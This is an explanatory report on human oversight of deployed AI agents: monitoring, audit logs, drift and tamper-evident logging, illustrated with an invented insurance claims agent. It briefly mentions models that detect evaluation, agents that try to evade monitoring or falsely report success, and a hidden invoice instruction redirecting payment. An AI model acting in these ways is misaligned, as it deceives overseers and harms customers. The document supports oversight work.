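# Audit logs, monitoring signals and drift detection for human oversight of deployed AI systems

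## What oversight after deployment involves

Human oversight of an AI system means watching the system while it is in use and stepping in when it causes harm or is about to. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law require it. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A person in front of a dashboard therefore does not count as oversight unless their presence reduces harm.

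Overseers seldom observe a system directly. They work from logs of what it did, figures that software computes from those logs, and tests repeated from time to time. This dependence on records has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI models that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. A user can read a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but an agent may have sent a payment before anyone reads anything. Responsibility for oversight is usually shared between the provider, which develops the system, places it on the market and can change the underlying model, and the deployer, which uses the system and sees the cases it handles each day.

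### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release, but these tests can miss problems that appear in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests run in controlled settings and that the same model can respond differently to the same input. For example, if an agent makes a certain mistake once in 2,000 runs on average, a test of 500 runs has a 78% chance of missing it, yet at 10,000 runs a day the mistake occurs about five times daily.

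Inputs change as well. People use a system in ways its testers did not imagine, and a tool built for office staff may end up being used by children or doctors, which changes how much harm an error can do. Vendors also release new versions quickly, so a deployer may be running a different version from the one it tested. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour in use.

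Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people must assess agents in real time. They reason that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, because designers build agents to work out their own steps, and that testing many-step behaviour costs far more than testing single answers. This establishes that some checking has to happen after release, but whether a person has to do it live depends on how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can undo it.

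NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation based its account on published papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The first workshop had 33 federal employees, the second had 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts took part in all. Staff began with 23 papers and expanded the list to 87, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes. The account is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often deployed systems fail, and its literature stops at June 2025, before much of the current use of agents.

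Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement, potentially continuous, of a system that has entered at least partial operation. They exclude measurements of wider trends, such as how many firms adopt AI, and divide the rest into six categories.

| Category | Question | Example of something to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether a model has become stale |
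| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Speed and downtime |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How well people and the system perform together over time |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts by the model to get round monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Use outside the provider's acceptable-use policy |
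| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on people other than the users |

The categories overlap, as their creators acknowledge. If an insurer's AI agent starts refusing valid claims, that is a functionality problem that may also be a compliance problem. If the insurer's reviewers approve the refusals without scrutiny, there is a human-factors problem too. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

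### Approving, watching and reviewing

People now usually call any arrangement that involves a person "human in the loop", which hides large differences. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* distinguished human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. In practice, a deployer chooses whether a person approves each action, watches and can interrupt, or reviews results in bulk afterwards.

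*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approving from watching by what happens if the person does nothing. If the action cannot go ahead, the person is a gate, or "in the loop". If it goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch, or "on the loop". For example, a payment that waits for a signature has a gate, while one that leaves in ten minutes unless somebody cancels it has a switch. When the reviewer is away, every payment stops under the first arrangement and none stops under the second, although an older scale of automation levels places the two side by side, as if the second gave the machine only a little more authority.

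In periodic review, someone reads logs of decisions that have already taken effect, and can influence later decisions by changing the system's settings or having it retrained. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read records of chats between students and an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. A delayed review is retrospective only if the decisions have already taken effect. If an insurer holds all payments until the evening, a reviewer who goes through the batch first can still stop any of them. Baum and Laux also count someone as overseeing a system if they set limits in advance and revise them after inspecting the results. This may be the only workable option when a system acts too fast for anyone to interrupt.

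People in different oversight positions can notice different problems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a step, such as a wrong account number. Someone who reads only weekly totals will also miss that error, but may notice a slow rise in refusals that no single case would show. Organisations therefore combine the positions. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for deterioration over many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

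The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who directs and approves every step to one who observes an agent and perhaps audits it later. It calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and recommends keeping approval for cases such as high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, adding case studies and new advice on multi-agent systems, among other things. Practitioners seem to be moving in the same direction. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move towards monitoring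 and intervening. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to reduce human involvement step by step as confidence in the system grew, a plan that depends on good evidence for that confidence.

Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee oversight either. Baum and Laux hold that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it is part of the process, not its overseer. They also define oversight so that approving cases, however carefully, never counts as oversight by itself. That seems too strict as a practical rule, since an approver who reads the cases and refuses the bad ones clearly reduces harm, although they do allow one person to hold both roles. It is hard to dispute their narrower point, which Mitchell and colleagues also make, that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, least of all when constant requests wear down the approver's attention.

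### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate oversight from control in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. In their scheme, a spending limit in the software and a human who must approve a transaction are both forms of control. Oversight detects failures, repairs them, or changes policy and incentives so that they happen less often. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer the next morning and reverses it is exercising oversight.

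Sources differ on where oversight ends and control begins. Gaube and colleagues count overriding a single output in real time as oversight, so the same action can be classed as either, depending on the source. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector at the end of a production line, whom a company may describe as overseeing the line or as part of it. More importantly, they note that oversight can prevent harm only when some form of control is available. An alarm with no means of stopping the agent only provides information. Deployers combine oversight and control in an oversight policy, a set of written rules that determines which actions run freely, which the software blocks and which go to a person.

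Manheim and Homewood also insist that saying a human is in the loop does not show that supervision is meaningful. The deployer has to name the risks and explain how the arrangement deals with each way it could fail. Where nothing better exists, they suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure.

### An invented example: the claims agent

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent reads claims, asks for documents, pays or refuses, and writes to customers. All figures here are invented. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, such as paying a forged invoice, refusing a valid claim, or sending medical details to the wrong address. The insurer's reviewers can examine 300 actions a day. A real insurer would not know how many actions were harmful and would have to estimate the number.

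If the reviewers pick their 300 cases at random, they see 3% of all actions and, on average, three of the 100 harmful ones. To find more of them, the insurer adds a monitor, which is software, often an AI model, that reads the records and scores or flags them. Suppose the monitor sorts one day's actions as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
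| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Three figures describe how well the monitor did:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags: 198 / 9,900 = 2%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of harmful actions that it fails to flag: 20 / 100 = 20%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 80 / 278, or about 29%.

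The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that get flagged, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in fifty, yet about seven flags in ten are mistaken because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The reviewers' workload also depends heavily on the false positive rate. At a rate of 5%, the monitor would raise 495 false alarms and 80 correct ones, and the reviewers could check little more than half of these 575 flags.

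Manheim and Homewood's measure also includes what happens after the monitor flags a harmful action. Coverage here means the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, which is 0.8 in this example. If reviewers recognise nine in ten of those, and can stop or repair three quarters of the ones they recognise, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54. The insurer prevents or repairs 54 of the day's 100 harmful actions, although its monitor flagged 80.

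### From record to decision and back

Oversight of the claims agent starts with an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the system did, under which configuration, and how people responded. The entries for one task, from the first instruction to the last action, form a trace. Software uses the log to compute monitoring signals, which are quantities meant to show a problem, such as the monitor's alert score or the weekly share of refused claims. Some cases are then escalated, meaning they are sent to a reviewer who accepts, changes or rejects what the agent proposed. The insurer studies the outcomes and revises its oversight policy, perhaps by lowering the sum the agent may pay without approval. The log also records these decisions and revisions, so other people can check them.

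The insurer has to use the whole cycle to answer three questions, one of which is whether the agent still behaves as it did. This requires a baseline, which is an earlier period or dataset for comparison, and a way to detect drift, which is a change over time in the system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between its outputs and the truth. A stable agent is not necessarily safe, because an agent that commits 100 harmful actions every day for months shows no drift.

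The insurer must also check whether its 300 daily reviews go to the right cases. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the human rejects or changes the agent's proposal. It gives an ambiguous hint, because it falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop reading the cases.

The last question is whether an outsider can confirm the answers to the other two. A regulator or court may have a legal right to ask, and customers have an interest in the answer. One participant in the NIST workshops wondered how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. This is a fair concern about the insurer, because it keeps the log, sets the monitor's threshold and employs the reviewers. An auditor who arrives a year later has only what the insurer chose to record, and needs a way to check that nobody has altered it since.

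## What an audit log has to record

Most deployed agents leave some record that an auditor could read, but developers usually design it for debugging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows that an agent sent a message, but not whose request authorised the recipient, which company policy allowed the message, or who can retract it.

### One claim, entry by entry

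Suppose a customer of the fictional insurer claims for a flooded kitchen and attaches a repair invoice for €2,400. The claims agent reads the invoice, asks a sub-agent to check whether the policy covers the damage, and proposes to pay. The monitor flags the payment because the bank account is new, and a reviewer rejects it. To reconstruct this later, the insurer needs roughly the following log entries, each of which also carries the task identifier, T-4471.

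| Entry | Follows | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 09:14:02 | Task opens | Claim and invoice; model version; hash of the system prompt; available tools |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:06 | Agent reads the invoice | Tool name; file requested; result: €2,400, account ending 7731 |
| 3 | 1 | 09:14:11 | Sub-agent checks the cover | Its own model version and prompt hash; question; answer: covered up to €5,000 |
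| 4 | 2, 3 | 09:14:19 | Agent proposes a payment | Tool name; amount, payee and account |
| 5 | 4 | 09:14:20 | Monitor scores the proposal | Score 0.81; threshold 0.70; monitor version |
| 6 | 5 | 09:14:20 | Software holds the payment | Version 12 of the oversight policy; the rule that applied |
| 7 | 6 | 10:40:15 | Reviewer opens the case | Reviewer's identity; what the screen showed |
| 8 | 7 | 10:41:03 | Reviewer rejects the payment | Decision; reason: the account belongs to neither the customer nor the repairer |
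| 9 | 8 | 10:41:04 | Software cancels the payment | Confirmation from the payment system |

The log needs two fields for the model version. A provider may sell a model under a general name and later switch that name to a newer version, so the insurer should log both the name it requested and the version that produced the output. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format that includes both.

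A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model, and it can run to many pages. The insurer can log the prompt's hash in each trace instead of the full text. A hash is a short string that software computes from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the insurer must also archive every prompt it has used. It must likewise keep every version of its oversight policy, because an auditor can't check a reference to "version 12" if the insurer has since overwritten that document.

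Proposals and results need separate entries because they can differ. A payment request may time out even though the bank has executed it, and an agent may report success after a failed call. Entry 9 therefore records the payment system's own confirmation rather than the agent's summary.

Entries 7 and 8 are most often missing from logs. If the reviewer had approved a forged invoice, an investigator would want to know whether the screen showed the invoice itself, which would suggest the reviewer was at fault, or only a summary and a score, which would suggest the fault lay with whoever designed the screen. The two times also show that the review took 48 seconds, which helps when the insurer tests whether its reviews are real.

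*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) acknowledges that even a complete trace gives only the order of events. It shows that the monitor flagged the payment before the reviewer rejected it, but the reviewer may have rejected it for another reason. Kainan and Hershman also log the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. This can help an investigator, although it may not match what led to the action.

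### Joining entries across systems

The software that opens a task creates an identifier and sends it with every request to a tool, a sub-agent or an outside service. Each recipient records the identifier in its own log, with the number of the entry that triggered the request. These links show the order of events even when clocks on different machines differ. If the payment system's clock were three seconds slow, the cancellation in entry 9 would seem to come before the reviewer's decision, but the link to entry 8 would still give the right order.

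*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) specifies a minimum trace that includes identifiers for the run, task and parent event, the accountable owner, and the outcome of any verification. Without such links, an operator has only a final answer and a few local logs. The paper's reference implementation does not yet log model identifiers, so its users could follow a chain of events without knowing which model acted.

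A trace should also show whose authority an agent was using and where its information came from. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 89 sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat these as two graphs. The delegation graph records how authority passes from the user through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. The information graph records where each piece of content originated and where it can flow. Suppose the kitchen invoice contained hidden text instructing the agent to pay a different account. The delegation graph would look normal because the insurer allows its agent to pay invoices. An investigator would find the fault in the information graph, which would show that the account number came from the hidden text.

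The information an audit log has to record is often kept in several places. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and settings were in use that day, and who had approved them. Ojewale and colleagues write that many organisations would have to assemble this from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Rao and colleagues also list logging across distributed infrastructure as one difficulty in monitoring deployed systems.

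Some information is missing even when every system logs its own work well. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem". If the sub-agent's answer, a fraud score and a payment limit determine whether a claim goes through, the rule that combined them may not appear in any of the three logs. The paper proposes an extra field that records which systems contributed to a decision, how their outputs were combined, and what the agreement between the systems specified. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that no single log captures the complete decision when several agents share the work. It suggests a common protocol for traces between agents, but leaves the formal specification to future work.

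A small failure rate at each hand-over adds up. If a claim passes through six systems and each of the five hand-overs independently preserves the identifier 98% of the time, about 90% of traces (0.98⁵) are complete. The insurer could try to match the rest by time, but 10,000 actions a day is about seven a minute, so matching to the nearest minute leaves several candidates. Real failures are less evenly spread. One supplier that never forwards the identifier breaks every trace that passes through it.

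When a supplier will not share its logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest a signed pointer. A fraud-checking company, for example, would give an insurer a signed reference to its own log entry, plus a few harmless fields such as the model version and the hashes of relevant files. If the company later produced the entry, an auditor could confirm that it was the original. The auditor could read the entry only if the company had kept it and agreed to share it.

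### What current schemas cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring tools common names for the data they record. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span as the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool execution. A span's fields include the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and the name of the tool. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends these fields to agents. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI traffic, the conventions also cover passing trace information through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

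Software that follows these conventions leaves out message content by default, and recording tool parameters is optional. With the default settings, the insurer's log would record that the agent called the payment tool, but not how much it paid or to whom. The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for an evaluation score and an explanation, which could hold the monitor's result, but none for a reviewer, an approval or the version of an oversight policy. The insurer could add its own fields, but another company's tools would need extra work to interpret them. OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions as in development and has moved them to a separate repository.

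Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, start from the business process instead of the model call. Their format has a log for each agent session and a signed statement that links those logs to an outcome, such as a change to a program or a resolved support ticket. A session log can name its parent session, so the format also covers sub-agents. One of their worked examples is close to the claims agent: a support agent applies a 14-day refund policy and denies a refund in 17 seconds. The statement must give the ticket, the order and an accountable owner, identified in this example by a team's email address. Naming a human reviewer is optional, and the statement identifies the reviewer only by a login or email address. In their example of a programmer working with an agent, the same person is both owner and reviewer.

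According to the paper, the signature shows that an authorised signer produced the statement and that nobody has edited it since. It can't show that the log is complete, because a session that never reached the logging software is absent from it. The paper also requires the log store and the signing key to be out of the agent's reach. It describes these components but doesn't report on them in operation, so it is evidence that such a record can be specified but gives little evidence of how well one works.

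Ojewale and colleagues cover a longer period, from the choice of a base model through adaptation and release to incidents in use. Every entry shares a core of fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. People add three types of entry themselves: approvals, waivers that permit a departure from the normal controls, and attestations, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. Each records the person responsible, the reason and the scope. A high-risk sector could require an approval on file before any deployment. Their open-source Python library shows that developers can attach such logging to common tools with little new code. They work through the bank example on paper, which is weaker evidence than a real investigation.

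| Information | OpenTelemetry | Kainan and Hershman | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name requested and version used | Both, optional | One model identifier |
| Content of inputs and outputs | Off by default | In the session log | Hash or redacted summary, with a pointer to fuller logs |
| Rules in force | No field | Optional copy of or link to policies | Configuration changes, approvals and waivers |
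| Human decision | No field | Optional name of reviewer | Person, reason and scope, mainly for releases |
| What the reviewer saw | No field | No field | References to supporting documents |

An insurer could combine the three, using OpenTelemetry for the technical steps, a process statement for each claim and a lifecycle trail for changes to the agent. It would still have to design entry 7 itself.

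### Delegation, oversight and repair

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to meet this requirement where people and AI work together, because many serious failures do not lie in any single output. They arise when nobody is sure who is in charge, when an overseer has the power to step in but does not use it, or when a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. The paper calls the lack of such events in the usual logs the interaction-trace gap, and proposes a minimum record with six elements. The examples below apply them to the claims agent.

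| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Transfer of authority | A reviewer allows the agent to settle the rest of a claim without asking again |
| Declared and observed role | The manual calls the agent an assistant, but staff pass on its refusals unread |
| Oversight checkpoint | A reviewer could have stopped a payment, and did or did not |
| Repair episode | A customer points out a misread date, and the agent reopens the claim |
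| Grounding signal | The agent asks which rooms flooded, and the customer confirms its summary |
| Owner of the final decision | A named employee answers for the refusal |

The paper compares its proposed record with other proposals for governing agents, and illustrates it with a made-up hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In that case, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 for its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The chat itself was enough to show what the customer had read. The proposed fields could have helped establish whether the airline meant its chatbot to settle such questions and whether anyone was responsible for checking its answers.

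Neither illustration tests whether investigators reach better conclusions with the extra fields. A direct test would give two groups the same incidents, show the fields to only one group, and compare their findings. Software can log a checkpoint or a transfer of authority as it happens, but the "observed role" is an interpretation that a person or another model would have to supply and could get wrong.

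The basic argument is still persuasive, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar one from the law of evidence. It argues that a record can formally comply with a logging duty and still not support oversight if it lacks the types and relations needed to answer the question at issue. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) gives a practical example. A development team installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, in about 32 person-hours over two working days, and could then inspect its model calls and diagnose errors. The traces identified the customer organisation but not the individual overseer. To record that person, the team would have had to change its login and logging systems, which might have reduced privacy.

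### The cost of a complete log

A full log of the claims agent would contain bank details, home addresses and medical reports. Tool parameters sometimes include passwords or access keys. The log would also record how quickly each reviewer worked and how often each disagreed with the agent, which an employer could use for surveillance. An attacker could use the log to find payments that scored below 0.70 and went through without human review, then imitate them to commit fraud.

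Storage is a smaller problem for text, although careless logging can use much more of it than necessary. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at every call, so a log of all inputs repeats the early messages many times. If each of 20 calls adds 5 kB, the new text comes to 100 kB, but the logged inputs total 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 kB. At 500 such tasks a day, the insurer would store about half a gigabyte instead of 50 MB. It can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and referring to it afterwards. Scanned documents take up far more space than text.

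OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons for leaving content out by default. It says content can go in the trace itself for testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only references in the trace. An engineer can then investigate a slow tool without opening anyone's medical file. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that organisations need a way to extract the minimum evidence for a particular dispute, and Ojewale and colleagues want access to the log to be logged too. These measures restrict who reads the data but don't reduce how much is stored, so it could still be stolen.

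Redaction removes sensitive details before the software writes the entry. It is hard to undo, which protects the details but can also prevent anyone from checking a decision that depended on them. In the kitchen claim, the reviewer relied on the account number, so if the insurer had deleted it, nobody could check whether the decision was right. Replacing the number with a consistent substitute loses less, since an investigator can still see that one account appears in 40 claims. A plain hash is a poor substitute because it can be easy to reverse. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly and look for a match. The insurer should use a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. Redaction software also misses details in free text, such as a diagnosis that a customer mentions in passing.

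Field encryption keeps the details but makes them unreadable without a key. The insurer can encrypt only the sensitive fields, leaving times, tool names and scores readable, and give each customer a separate key. To erase a customer's data later, it destroys that key and leaves the rest of the log intact. But it can no longer search the encrypted fields in the ordinary way, and accidentally losing a key destroys evidence. The monitor must either read each action before encryption or hold keys itself, which makes it a target. Encryption also gives little protection if an intruder obtains both the log and the keys. Ojewale and colleagues leave encryption out of their prototype and say that anyone logging sensitive data would have to add it.

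Another approach is to keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. The insurer might hold full content for 90 days and basic fields for five years, but the full content would then be gone if a customer complained in the fourth month. It could keep full content longer for every flagged action and a random 3% of the others. On the day described earlier, that would be 278 flagged actions and about 292 others, or 5.7% of the total. The insurer would retain full content for all 80 harmful actions that the monitor caught, but on average for fewer than one of the 20 it missed, so investigators would have the least evidence about failures that nobody noticed at the time. A larger random sample would reduce this problem but give customers less privacy.

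To answer questions about trends, the insurer may need only totals, such as refusals per week and region. Small totals can still expose people, for instance when a village has one claimant. Differential privacy, which Ojewale and colleagues list as future work for audit trails, adds random noise to each published figure so that one person's presence or absence barely changes the likely results. If each person adds at most one to a count, the commonly used Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5 this is about 2.8, which hardly matters in a total of 1,400 refusals but would hide a rise from two to four in a small region. Totals can't help a customer who disputes a single refusal, so the insurer has to keep individual records for at least as long as it expects such disputes.

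## Making logs tamper-evident

The insurer keeps its own log, which may later be used against it in court. Suppose a reviewer approved a forged invoice, and a manager with access to the log later changes "approves" to "rejects" so that the loss looks like a fault in the payment software. In an ordinary database, this may take a single command and leave no trace for an auditor to find. A tamper-evident log makes the change detectable but does not prevent it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

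### Hash chains

Hashes, which identify prompts in the log, can also reveal changes to its entries. The widely used SHA-256 function turns text of any length into a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. An auditor who recorded an entry's hash on the day it was logged could therefore check a year later whether the entry had changed, but would have to record a separate hash for every entry.

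A hash chain reduces this to one hash for the whole log, because the software includes the previous hash each time it computes a new one:

h₈ = H(entry 8, h₇)  
h₉ = H(entry 9, h₈)

If the manager changes entry 8, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 9. Replacing the stored hash changes h₉, which breaks the link to entry 10, and so on to the end of the log. The last hash, called the head, depends on every entry. An auditor who has a copy of the head can detect a change anywhere before it.

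Without an independent copy, the chain offers much less protection. The manager could cut off the last 50 entries, and the remainder would still pass every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents that write genomes, warns that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". The manager could also alter an old entry and recompute every later hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording and chaining one event took about 48 microseconds on an ordinary Apple computer. At that speed, it would take about three minutes to rebuild a year of the claims agent's log, which has one entry for each of its 3.65 million actions.

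### Merkle trees

To check an old entry against the head of a chain, an auditor has to process every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving a chain of 80 million events contains a particular event might require 800 MB of data. Their prototype, which used a form of Merkle tree, needed only 3 KB. Software builds a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The first eight entries of the kitchen claim give the following tree.

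| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈ |
| Pairs | h₁₋₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₋₄, h₅₋₆, h₇₋₈ |
| Fours | h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄), and likewise h₅₋₈ |
| Root | R₈ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈) |

Suppose an auditor holds R₈ and the insurer produces entry 5, the monitor's score of 0.81, along with three hashes: h₆, h₇₋₈ and h₁₋₄. The auditor hashes entry 5 to get h₅, combines it with h₆ to get h₅₋₆, combines that with h₇₋₈ to get h₅₋₈, and combines that with h₁₋₄. If the result equals R₈, entry 5 was in the log when the insurer computed the root. The auditor does not need to read the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

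The root changes whenever the log grows, so the auditor must also check that today's log contains yesterday's entries unchanged. Suppose yesterday's log had six entries and the root R₆ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆), and today's has eight. The insurer sends h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. The auditor recomputes R₆ from the first two hashes and R₈ from all three. If both results match the roots that the insurer issued, both logs begin with the same six entries. The hashes that the insurer sends are called a consistency proof, and a log of a million entries requires at most 21 of them.

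*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies both proofs for public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. The log adds one prefix before hashing an entry and another before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

These structures also allow personal data to be deleted, because the proofs can be checked using only hashes. Schneier and Kelsey computed their chain from the encrypted entries, so an insurer that destroys a customer's key makes the content unreadable without breaking the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues, however, derive each event's key from a key for its whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can derive an erased event key again and read the event.

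### Protecting old entries from an intruder

An intruder who takes over the logging machine normally gets its keys too, and could use them to forge earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey prevent this with a key that changes after every entry. The machine shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each entry, replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. The hash can't be reversed, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't recover the key for entry 500. The intruder can write false entries from then on and delete old ones, but can't replace old entries with convincing fakes, a property called forward security. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A₀ and will detect tampering with old entries the next time it checks the log. The scheme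 does not protect customers against the insurer if the insurer also runs the trusted machine and therefore knows A₀.

### Witnesses and public anchors

An operator can sign each root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Once an outsider has a signed root, the operator cannot plausibly deny having issued it. But a dishonest insurer could keep two logs, showing the regulator one in which a reviewer examined a refused claim and the customer's lawyer another in which the agent acted alone. Both logs would have valid signatures and proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view can defeat their auditing mechanisms. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they have received, or that the operator publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

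A witness does this comparison as a service. It stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new root only if the log provides a valid proof that the two are consistent. Outsiders accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends requiring N signatures from a fixed pool of M witnesses. Two conflicting roots need 2N signatures in total, so at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both. If the rule is four out of five, an insurer needs three dishonest witnesses to maintain a split view. With three out of five it needs one, and with two out of five it needs none, because it can show each version to a different pair. The regulator and the lawyer must also rely on the same pool.

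Having many witnesses adds little protection if one organisation can influence them all. A Transparency.dev post describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network and backs it with its own reputation. The post calls for more independent operators.

Another option is anchoring, in which the operator regularly sends the log's latest root to a place where the operator cannot change it, such as a timestamping service, a public transparency log or a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The location matters because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log within the operator's own trust domain still requires people to trust the operator.

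Bindschaedler and colleagues built their recorder around a blockchain but recommend one only for disputes between parties who have not agreed on an intermediary in advance. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For two companies with an agreed auditor, they say a timestamping service or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper. The fictional insurer already has a regulator, so sending the regulator a root every night would probably give it most of the benefit.

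Anchoring protects only what the log contained at the last anchor. A dishonest operator can still rewrite later entries, and may delay the next anchor to gain time, so someone has to watch for late anchors. Because the anchor holds only a hash, if the insurer loses the entries, the anchor shows that a log existed but nobody can recover its contents.

### The cost of tamper evidence

Agent Flight Recorder intercepts each tool call and records it as a structured event in a hash chain. After every 100 events, it computes a Merkle root Mₜ, links the batch to the previous one through Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), and posts Rₜ to a blockchain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch will point to a root for which no events exist.

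The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the software prepares and signs an anchor whenever it closes a batch. For 100,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated anchoring costs of $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. They measured the computation each anchor needs but assumed the fees and the price of the currency.

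If the claims agent produced one event per action, the insurer would post 100 anchors a day and pay about $0.23 a day on the cheaper network or $689 on the main one. If actions were spread evenly over the day and every anchor went out on time, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 14 minutes of the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often the verifier noticed.

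| Alteration | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
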